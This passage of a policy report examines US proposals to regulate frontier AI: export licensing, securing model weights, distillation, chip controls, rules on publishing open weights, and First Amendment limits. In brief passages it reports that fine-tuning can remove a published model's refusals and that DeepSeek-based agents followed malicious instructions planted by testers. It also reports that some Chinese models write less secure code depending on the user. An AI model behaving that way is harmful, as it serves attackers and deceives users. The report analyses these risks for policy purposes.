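The claim is true of Anthropic during those 18 days, because Lutnick's letter required a licence. It is less accurate for OpenAI, which could legally have released GPT-5.6 in June without permission. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, so its consent was not entirely free. In practice, both companies faced most of what a licensing law would impose, without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that such a law could include.

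The think tank says secret criteria could hide favouritism. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. The think tank has no evidence that this has happened. It accepts that an administration may sometimes need to stop a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review in those cases.

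Any statute would also have to choose between the two tests that Hoefer describes. The first measures marginal risk, or how much a model adds to what an adversary can already get. Under the second, a model fails if it has a sensitive ability, regardless of what adversaries already have. Fable might well have passed the first test if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, but almost every frontier model would fail the second. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second because it is easier to apply, as officials don't need to know what every foreign model can do. A law should specify the first test for hosted models, because the government can cut off access later if a decision to allow a model turns out to be wrong.

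### Securing weights against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything that an export control is meant to withhold. US law already punishes such theft, with up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets for a foreign government. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems for China's benefit. Prosecution can deter employees in the United States but has little effect on intelligence officers in China, so the main protection has to be the developer's own security.

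In 2024, the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a developer should probably be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough resources of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | One professional hacker | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, $1 million and several months |
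| 4 | Leading state agency, in an ordinary operation | 100 people, $10 million and a year |
| 5 | Leading state agency, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years |

A foreign government that badly wants a frontier model could mount the last kind of attack. RAND concluded that no developer could yet resist such an attack, and that reaching level 5 would take years and help from the security agencies. It recommended simpler steps first, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them and paying outsiders to try to break in.

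Limiting how much data can leave the network also helps, because weights are much larger than text. An ordinary connection of one gigabit a second could carry out the larger hypothetical model's 400 gigabytes in under an hour. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to only about 8 gigabytes. If the servers could send out no more than 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 20 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits. They work less well against an insider who can walk out with a disk.

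The proposals in Congress have been much less specific. The 2024 framework from Senator Mitt Romney and his colleagues would have made developers follow cybersecurity standards to keep models from leaking early or reaching adversaries, but it did not say how strong the defences had to be. California's SB 53, a transparency law enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum. It also counts stolen weights as a reportable safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company could discover that a foreign agency had copied its best model and have no duty under that provision to tell the state.

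The FRONTIER Act would give the government a better opportunity to require strong security, because an official could set minimum requirements for large developers' safety plans. Those could include RAND's security level 3 for every covered model and level 4 for models that help substantially with cyberattacks. Nobody can currently meet level 5, so requiring it immediately would amount to a ban on training. Any federal law should also require developers to report a suspected theft within a day or two, even if nobody has been hurt, so that other companies can check for the same intruder.

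Government testing can itself add to the risk of theft. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department ask developers for their models' weights, which would put several companies' best models in one place. The national laboratories protect nuclear secrets and are probably more secure than most companies, but testing a model on the developer's own servers avoids making another copy that could be stolen.

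These duties should end when a developer decides to publish a model's weights, because guarding a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. But the weights of a model still being tested need protection even if the developer plans to publish them, because the tests might show that the developer shouldn't.

### Distillation

Distillation copies only part of a model, because the new model learns mainly what was covered by the questions put to the original. A rival therefore often focuses on a skill its own model lacks, such as writing software.

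In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month.

Only Anthropic has the account records, so outsiders can't check these figures, and the company gains if Congress restricts its competitors. The figures measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, so Claude's answers may explain little of its progress. Still, the totals are large enough to show that competitors can collect a lot of a model's output through the service its developer sells.

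Copying is cheap for the company that does it. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens. At $30 per million tokens, the price OpenAI set for output from its strongest GPT-5.6 model, they would cost about $960,000, compared with $167 million to train the larger hypothetical model.

Developers also struggle to spot the copying while it happens. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, or 11 a day over two months, which is fewer than a busy programmer might send. The developer has to find accounts that send related questions or share a method of payment, and a careful rival can vary both. Some honest customers look just as suspicious, such as a bank that sends long runs of similar questions to generate thousands of sample complaints for training its customer-service software.

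Export law also cannot easily control a model's answers. Requiring a licence for each answer would be absurd, and an ordinary answer, such as an explanation of how to write a good database query, contains no military secret. Such answers are valuable to a rival that has millions of them. Even if a developer blocked every foreign account, a company in another country could buy answers from American customers or collect those that users post online.

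A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, would have the government identify foreign companies that extract abilities from American models and expose them to export restrictions and sanctions. This would hurt a company that needs American chips or sells to American customers more than one that already relies on Chinese suppliers. The penalties would also come only after the copying, and the government would depend heavily on evidence from companies accusing their competitors. Congress should require officials to check that evidence themselves and give a named company a chance to answer.

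Identity checks would act earlier. S.5616 would have required them for foreign customers of cloud providers and chip sellers, and Congress could extend them to anyone who buys a very large number of answers from a frontier model. A high threshold would spare ordinary users, but it would miss 24,000 small accounts unless developers could share information about fraudulent ones. A law protecting developers from antitrust claims for sharing it would have few drawbacks and might help more than a ban.

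Developers can also make copying harder by showing customers only a summary of a reasoning model's intermediate steps, which are especially useful for training another model. But the summary leaves a doctor or an auditor less able to see how the model reached its answer.

### Chips and rented computing

A foreign company that obtains weights or answers still needs chips to use them. Export controls on chips therefore limit who can train and run powerful models, including stolen ones, but they restrict some tasks much more than others.

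Suppose again that a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. Training the larger hypothetical model would take about 83 million chip-hours, or 35 days on 100,000 chips, so a shortage of chips would slow it greatly. Training the smaller hypothetical model on 32 billion tokens of copied answers would take only about 6,700 chip-hours, or less than seven hours on 1,000 chips. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival that builds a frontier model from scratch, but they barely affect distillation by a rival that already has a decent model of its own.

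Their effect also depends on how many licences the government grants. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. At the speed assumed here, that many chips could in theory train the larger hypothetical model in four days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the main chip involved.

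A Chinese developer can get around a ban on chip sales by renting restricted chips in a data centre in another country. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November to address this, and the permanent ban in the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would go further. Both would work best against large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks and are hard to hide from the owner of a data centre. One copy of a stolen model with 400 billion weights can run on eight suitable chips, so these controls can limit how many copies a foreign agency runs at once but cannot stop it from running one.

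## Publishing model weights under the proposed rules

A developer that publishes its model's weights lets anyone download the file that other companies spend heavily to protect. Most of the proposals in Congress would allow this, and the main House bill would require little more than a public report. But some proposals impose duties that no developer can perform once other people have copies of the weights. Lawmakers setting any US limit would also have to deal with Chinese developers, who publish models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

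### What counts as deploying a model

Under S.5616, a U.S. Senate bill, a developer deploys a model when it provides access to the model outside the developer's custody. The bill gives "open source" release as an example. Many programmers reserve that term for releases that include code and training data, so a developer that published only weights might argue that the example didn't apply. That argument would probably fail, because the weights would still have left the developer's custody.

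The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers publishing weights, because third parties can then copy and modify them. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exception makes sense for an outside testing firm, but a developer could post weights publicly under a licence that permits only "evaluation" and claim that it had not deployed the model. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exception to named testers.

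Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

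If the NSA missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, even if that meant publishing the weights. For example, if a staff shortage delayed the review until June, a developer that applied on 1 March could publish at the start of May, regardless of what the reviewers later found.

The table also includes the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model statute that has not been introduced as a bill. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, wrote it as a draft for Congress. An entry of "Not confirmed" means the proposal may well settle the point.

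| Text | Does publishing weights count? | Before publication | Who is responsible for a modified version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 | Yes, as deployment | Official test and notice; the government may review and prohibit | Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model is a developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, as deployment; also an example of a substantial modification | Public report; risk assessment by large developers | Unclear for outsiders who add little computing |
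| AI Kill Switch Act | Perhaps not, if the company offers no hosted access | No approval | Not confirmed |
| American AI Security Act | Not confirmed | NSA review of 30 to 60 days | Not confirmed |
| Ball's draft | Yes, as a separate "distribution mode" | Published safety plan from the biggest spenders | Whoever changes the weights is the developer of that version |

Ball's draft is the only one of these texts that separates publishing weights from hosting a model, installing it on a customer's device, and releasing it with its code and data. The distinction is useful because the risks differ greatly. A licensing bill could adopt Ball's four categories and set a different test for each.

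### One developer under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027 in its July form. An American company has earned $300 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI development, which makes it a large frontier developer. In April 2028 it starts selling hosted access to the larger hypothetical model from the discussion of thresholds. It plans to publish the weights that October.

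By April the company must have a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The company must also pay a fee to cover the cost of running the register. Operating a frontier model without a statement could cost $10,000 a day. The Under Secretary cannot refuse registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

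The company also publishes a transparency report in April, since the model is new. It may need another in October, because the bill also requires one for a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. The bill's three examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model, and "releasing a model weight". So the company can't rely on the April report just because the model hasn't changed.

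However, the definition covers a change only if it makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The better reading is that publication always requires a new assessment, since otherwise the example would have little point, but the company might argue that its April assessment already covered the danger. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists criteria for substantial modifications among the rules due within 180 days of enactment, which would be 28 August 2027 here. Those criteria should state that a first publication of weights always qualifies.

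The company would then test the model again under its own safety plan. In April it tested a hosted model with filters, account checks and staff watching for misuse. None of these would protect the published version, so a useful October test would have to use a copy retrained to be dangerous, as OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss did. The bill doesn't require this, but the Under Secretary could require it through the minimum requirements for safety plans. This may be the most valuable rule on open weights that the office could write.

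The October report must include the test results and any general restrictions on the model. For a hosted model, a restriction might be a filter that blocks requests for malware. For published weights, it would usually be a sentence in the licence. The company may remove details that would help an attacker, but it must explain the omission and send the Under Secretary the full version.

Suppose the retrained copy completed an attack on a simulated corporate network. Unless the developer's own safety plan ruled out releasing such a model, the developer could truthfully report the result and publish the weights at the same time. To prevent the release, the Commerce Secretary would have to serve an emergency order before learning of the result from the report.

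Congress could fix this with little disruption by requiring a developer to send the report to the Under Secretary 60 days before it first publishes a frontier model's weights. This company already sells hosted access, so its customers could still use the model during those two months, though they couldn't run it themselves. The wait would be harder on a developer that only publishes weights, because it would have no product to sell in the meantime.

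Trahan's November revision could change any of this.

### Duties that a publisher cannot perform

Once the company publishes the weights, its duty to protect them mostly ends, because the FRONTIER Act requires a safety plan to secure only "nonpublic" weights.

The section on incidents is less carefully drafted. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. These incidents include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, and the section doesn't limit this to weights that are still private. If the developer's licence forbade users to remove the model's safeguards, each user who did so would arguably have made an unauthorised modification. The developer would then have to report every case it learned of, possibly several a day.

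A licence that allowed any modification would avoid the problem, since no change would be unauthorised. The bill would therefore give developers a small reason to drop licence terms against misuse. The list also includes "loss of control" of a model, which the bill doesn't define, and a developer that publishes weights deliberately gives up control of the copies. Ball's draft avoids part of the problem because its clause on unauthorised access and modification covers only "unreleased" weights. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could copy that word and define loss of control as an event the developer didn't intend.

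The AI Kill Switch Act conflicts more seriously with publishing weights. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring covered companies to remain able to stop their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, penalties for ordinary violations reach $2 million a day, which comes to $730 million a year. If the rules extended to downloaded copies, a company that published weights would be in violation from the first day and would have no way to return to compliance.

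This would matter most for older models. A model that meets the bill's revenue test has usually been on sale for some time, and its owner might want to publish the weights after releasing a better one. A small laboratory that had never sold hosted access could probably publish an equally capable model without any shutdown duty. Congress could remove the conflict by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control, as California's legislators did when they amended SB 1047. That would permit publication, so the bill would need a separate test to prevent dangerous releases.

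Ball's draft has a more workable version of the duty. It would require a developer that spends at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety plan. The plan would have to state whether and how the developer can shut down hosted copies or disable dangerous abilities "under its control". A company that publishes weights could meet that requirement by stating that it has no control over other people's copies.

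### Liability for modified versions

Suppose a programmer downloads the published model, removes its refusals and posts the result under a new name. A criminal gang then uses that version to shut down a hospital chain. The hospitals could sue the gang, but would be unlikely to find it. The programmer might be easier to find, but only the original developer has much money to pay damages.

Neither S.5616 nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the hospitals a right to sue any of them. The case would depend mainly on state negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. The developer would point out that two other people made their own choices after it published the model. The hospitals would reply that both choices were easy to predict, because OpenAI's researchers had shown in 2025 that fine-tuning could reduce a published model's refusals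 to nearly zero.

S.5616 would put duties on the programmer instead. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model counts as a developer, so the programmer would have to run the official test and notify the government before posting the new version. This might restrain a company that sells modified models, but an anonymous programmer in another country would ignore it. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty applies to the model's "frontier developer", and someone who spent a few thousand dollars removing safeguards probably wouldn't qualify unless the law counted the original training as theirs.

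Ball tries to guide the courts without writing a new liability rule. A judge or jury would consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control" of it when the harm occurred. Material control requires both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in that setting. The original developer might keep some legal authority through its licence, but it would not have material control because it couldn't access the gang's computers.

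The draft creates no presumption either way, and a court could still find the decision to publish careless, but listing control as a factor favours the publisher. If a criminal misused a hosted model with good filters, its developer would have material control and might lose the case, while a competitor that had given everyone the same abilities without filters could argue that it had no control. Courts would get the incentives right more often if they also considered the control a developer had before it chose to publish. Ball's own definition of a developer supports this approach, since it includes deciding whether, when and how to make weights available.

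### From a proposed ban to official support

The strongest proposed restriction on publication came from Gladstone AI, a small company that the US State Department hired to study the national security risks of advanced AI. Its March 2024 report called on Congress to urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms for offenders. The State Department did not adopt the report as its own position.

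A criminal ban has one advantage over the later bills, which is that it would apply before publication without any review, so a developer could not exploit a slow office or a missing waiting period. But lawmakers would have to define a "powerful" model precisely enough to justify a prison sentence. A ban with a threshold of 10^26 operations would make it a crime to publish the larger hypothetical model even if a foreign model that anyone could download was better at hacking and biology. The same ban would still allow publication of a smaller but more dangerous model. S.5616 is milder because it would prohibit publishing only those models that had failed a review.

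Federal policy then shifted toward open release. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised against restricting weights at that time. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and treated open models as a strategic asset, arguing that they could become global standards in business and research and that the United States needed leading ones of its own. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and asked NTIA to help smaller companies adopt open models.

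The Action Plan also directed CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. But it did not specify how dangerous a model must be before the government would want its developer to keep the weights private, which is the question the bills have to settle.

Later federal documents haven't settled it either. Broadband Breakfast reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to MeriTalk, the June executive order invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. This kind of staged release works well for hosted access but poorly for publication, because putting weights on a public website makes them available to everyone at once.

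The administration's interventions in June concerned closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If officials continued to intervene only against closed models, a company could protect itself against a sudden suspension by publishing its weights, since no order could then take the model away from its users. A government that wants to control the most dangerous releases should not give developers this incentive, because publishing weights is irreversible.

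### The benefits of open weights, and the evidence for them

Lower cost is the benefit of publishing weights with the best evidence. When a developer publishes weights, any company with suitable servers can sell access to the model, and the sellers compete. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition among cloud giants such as Amazon and Microsoft and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks pushes prices towards the cost of computing. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average.

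That benefit was limited because closed models still handled about 80% of use in the same study, even though open ones often caught up within months. Nagle and Yue see this as wasted money, and estimate that better choices could have saved customers nearly $25 billion in 2025. But some customers may have chosen closed models for their reliability or support, or because a legal department wouldn't approve a Chinese model. A lower price per word also doesn't help a firm that needs more attempts to get a correct answer.

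The evidence on competition is more mixed. Open weights clearly increase the number of companies that can sell a given model. They increase competition among developers less, because someone still has to pay for training, and a company that gives away its weights must earn the money elsewhere. A law that made publication difficult would also hurt start-ups that build products on models they could not afford to train.

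Privacy gives some customers a strong reason to run a model on their own machines. Data that stays on a hospital's machines is out of reach of the developer, its employees and anyone who breaks into the developer's servers. It is also harder for outsiders to demand in court. In 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order exempted some business customers, including those whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing, so a good contract can give much of the same protection. A small clinic that runs a model on a badly secured server may have less protection for its data than one that pays a careful host.

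Customers who run a model locally can keep using it for as long as they like. In the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic's customers around the world lost Claude Fable 5 for 18 days because of a dispute in which they had no part, while people running downloaded models were unaffected. Developers also retire old hosted models, which can break software that a customer has spent months adjusting. However, any fault in a local copy remains until someone repairs it.

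The main example of open models helping security work is Hugging Face's reported use of them to defend itself in July. One second-hand account is thin evidence, but defenders in general have reason to use open models. They have to study malware and test attacks on their own systems, and a hosted model's filters may block both. A vetted-access programme can provide much of the same help if it admits small companies and volunteers as well as large firms. Academic researchers also benefit from open weights, and hosted access only partly replaces those benefits.

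Not all the benefits of open weights depend on having the newest model. A hospital that summarises records or a firm that sorts customer complaints may do well with a model from last year. Only security work clearly needs the latest models, because attackers keep up with them too. A limit on the few most capable models would therefore preserve much more of the benefit than a general ban on open weights, provided the limit ended once those models were no longer unusual.

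### How much time a block would buy

Even a perfectly enforced US limit would work only until someone abroad published an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Its earlier estimates were about a year in late 2024 and about three months in late 2025. In July 2026, AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

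Epoch's figure describes general ability across many tests, while AISI's covers only hacking. Both figures are averages of past releases. A developer may prepare its model for well-known tests, and the model may then do worse on unfamiliar work, which would make the true gap longer. The figures compare published models only with closed models that have already been released, so they leave out any that AI companies are using internally.

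The time a block buys also depends on how advanced the blocked model is. A model that matches the best closed one on the day of its planned release could be unique among open-weight models for the whole of the lag. Most open-weight models are already some way behind:

months bought = foreign lag − months the blocked model is behind the best closed model

| How far behind the best closed model | If foreign weights lag by 4 months | If they lag by 7 months |
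|---|---|---|
| Level with it | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 months behind | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 months behind | None | 3 months |

A regulator's 90-day review of a model in the second row would use up the entire shorter lag, so people could download an equally capable foreign model by the time the review ended.

The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose companies use a new closed model to find and repair flaws, halving the number of exposed systems every two months. Two months after that model's release, an American developer wants to publish the weights of an equally capable one. Half of the systems are still exposed. If the government blocks publication and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model two months later, a quarter are still exposed. If the foreign model instead comes seven months after the closed one, only about 9% are. Either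 delay would leave criminals with far fewer victims.

The calculation holds only if defenders can use the closed model. If its developer offers it to only a few large companies, or its filters block requests to look for flaws, the delay achieves very little. Any law that blocks publication for security reasons should therefore require early access for the people who maintain important software.

Defences in biology can take years to build, so a block on publishing weights would make sense there mainly as part of a longer restriction that other countries shared.

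If the government delayed the release of every frontier model's weights by four months, developers would still release new American weights at the same rate as before, each four months late. Defenders would have a constant head start, which could be quite valuable. But the delays would not add up from one model to the next, so the rule would never produce the years of protection that some of its supporters have in mind.

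American limits could also slow foreign developers a little, which would lengthen the lag. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the military had built a tool on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A Chinese team that could no longer start from American weights would lose some help, though less than when the best open-weight models were American. The best open-weight model in AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2, came from the Chinese company Zhipu, so Chinese teams now have strong domestic weights to build on.

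### Chinese open-weight models and the American response

The leading Chinese open-weight model families are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights. It attributes this mainly to price, and to American companies releasing models too irregularly for customers to plan around the next one. The institute is arguing for its own remedy, but its description of irregular releases fits OpenAI, which released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model in more than five years.

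Chinese models carry extra risks for users. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their work. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants people to buy American, but outsiders can download the model and repeat the test. The Manhattan Institute adds that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is, and that Beijing's content rules affect what the models will discuss. If a US limit drove customers from American weights to Chinese ones, it might make them less safe without changing the number of people who have a capable model.

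The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. Senator Hawley's 2025 bill would go much further by banning imports of Chinese AI.

A ban on government devices is easier to defend than an import ban, because an agency can choose its own tools without criminalizing anyone else's choices. It would not keep a model from criminals, though, and it would have to define clearly what counts as relying on a Chinese model. Suppose an American company fine-tunes Qwen to sort email and sells the product to a federal office. The company runs it on its own servers, so no messages go to China. The remaining danger is a fault or hidden behaviour that survived the fine-tuning. The sponsors could write the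 ban to cover that product, but they would also need rules for a company that used a Chinese model only to generate practice questions for an American one.

Banning Chinese models also leaves a gap unless an American model can replace them. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading AI companies protection from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies already want the antitrust protection, which would give Congress leverage to negotiate.

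The think tank admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. The best Chinese weights have a measured lag of about four months behind the closed frontier, so an American release would have to trail by less than that to beat them, and a 90-day evaluation would take up three of those months. The company would also be publishing a model very similar to its main product, and a rival could use the weights to generate training data on its own machines, without the fraudulent accounts that a developer might spot. The bargain might work better for models that are good at ordinary business tasks and deliberately weak at hacking or biology, if developers can learn to separate those abilities reliably.

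These calculations would change if China restricted its own developers, and there are a few signs that it might. Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed while publishing smaller ones. In a September 2025 framework on AI safety, the Chinese government warned that criminals could misuse open-source models. China also has a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. It added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses in 2020, while Washington was pressing for the app's sale, and it could add model weights to the same list.

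For now, the evidence that China will keep supporting open models is stronger. Chinese government plans in 2025 promoted open-source AI, and free models attract foreign users to Chinese companies that many customers would otherwise avoid. A company that keeps its largest model closed may simply want to charge for it. Policy is most likely to change if Chinese officials come to see a model as a danger to China itself, since criminals there can download the same weights as criminals elsewhere.

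If China did stop publishing frontier weights, an American limit would be effective until the next-best foreign developer caught up. Companies in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also publish models. If the best of them were a year behind the closed frontier, blocking the release of an American model two months behind it would delay the spread of that model's capabilities by ten months instead of two. American and Chinese limits would therefore be much more effective together than either would be alone, which gives the two governments a reason to negotiate about publication even while they compete over chips.

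## Free speech limits on restricting publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and a developer could invoke it to challenge any law that barred publishing model weights. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still called the question unclear in late October. Older cases about computer code suggest that Congress could stop a developer from publishing a demonstrably dangerous model if the law used the right procedure.

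### Prior restraint and regulation of function

A prior restraint stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust prior restraints because the public never sees the suppressed speech, and because people who need an official's permission tend to censor themselves. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and later courts have used his phrase as a test.

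The government has more freedom to regulate what a thing does than what it expresses. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about California's SB 1047, gives the example of a state that bans fires in a dry year. The ban is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

The test a court applies depends on how a law affects speech. A law aimed at the content of speech faces strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A law aimed at what a model does that also restricts some speech faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without restricting much more speech than necessary. If a law affects no speech at all, the government needs only a rational basis for it.

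### Licences to publish, from films to encryption

A law that requires a license for speech is a prior restraint, but courts allow some such laws if they include safeguards. The safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland convicted him, though it conceded that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that censors could delay a film only for a short, fixed time, that they must go to court and prove their case, and that courts must rule promptly.

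*Freedman* is still good law, but later decisions have narrowed it. In a 1990 case about business licences, three justices would have dropped the requirement that the government start the lawsuit. In 2002 the Court decided that park permits did not need these safeguards, because the city issued them without regard to what anyone planned to say.

The best-known attempt to apply *Freedman* to software is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the program's source code, his paper about it or his instructions in English. The rules treated posting encryption software online as an export.

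Two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and that the code's ability to run on a computer did not remove its First Amendment protection. They also found that the licensing system lacked the procedural safeguards *Freedman* requires. Officials had 90 days to decide, but that limit did not apply if they referred an application to the president. Internal appeals had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

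The decision is not binding, because the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion less than five months after it appeared (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then settled and let Bernstein post his work, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

The law professor Peter Junger wanted to put encryption code on his course website. The government let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The export rules had since changed, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were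 lawful. Its holding on source code still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

Both decisions concern source code, which people write and read. Weights are closer to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein is right that the *Bernstein* panel left object code undecided, because it ruled only on source code. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) wrongly says that the panel refused to protect object code. Such a refusal would help a government that wanted to restrict weights.

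### DVD locks, printed guns and the hydrogen bomb

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) helps the government more. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright law that bans such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The court applied only intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. The decision remains good law. Weights that nobody can read should not get more protection, merely for being code, than a program that people can read. The court also upheld the order even though copies were already widespread online, which weakens the argument that courts would reject any US limit once similar foreign weights were available.

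The dispute over files for 3D-printed guns is an even closer parallel, because it concerned a licence to post dangerous files. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for a plastic pistol because posting them might require an export licence. The company sued, but in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. The court relied on the public interest in national security and did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, and several states sued to block the settlement.

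Control over most files for 3D-printing guns passed to the Commerce Department in 2021, after the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked the transfer. The department's rules require a licence to post a file that a printer can turn into a gun with little further work, but exempt most other published software. Congress could copy this approach for model weights by requiring a licence to publish a finished file that a computer can use, but not to publish research papers or training methods.

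*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is a rare case in which a court blocked publication because it considered the information dangerous. The magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, pieced together from unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it under the Atomic Energy Act. Before an appeals court could rule, a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. The judge's order set no binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on this part of the act.

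The case suggests that a judge might block the publication of weights that gave real help in building a weapon of mass destruction, but the government would need strong evidence. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI had no clear effect on novices' ability to complete the main biological tasks. The government would have a stronger argument for blocking a model that had repeatedly broken into well-defended networks. Even then, a court order would serve no purpose once someone abroad published an equally capable model, just as the newspaper's letter ended the case against the magazine.

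### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not generally speech because people don't use them to exchange ideas. Weights tell a machine what to do, and even an expert can't understand them by reading them. He also argues that weights don't become speech just because they convey information about themselves. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but the padlock still isn't speech. The *Lawfare* article adds that no human writes a model's weights and that the model's answers include things neither its developer nor its user knows or believes.

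The fact that people cannot read model weights does not settle whether a ban on publishing them restricts speech. Nobody can read the pits on a CD, yet a law against selling CDs would plainly restrict speech. A better way to distinguish weights from CDs is that a CD holds a work somebody made, while a model produces new text.

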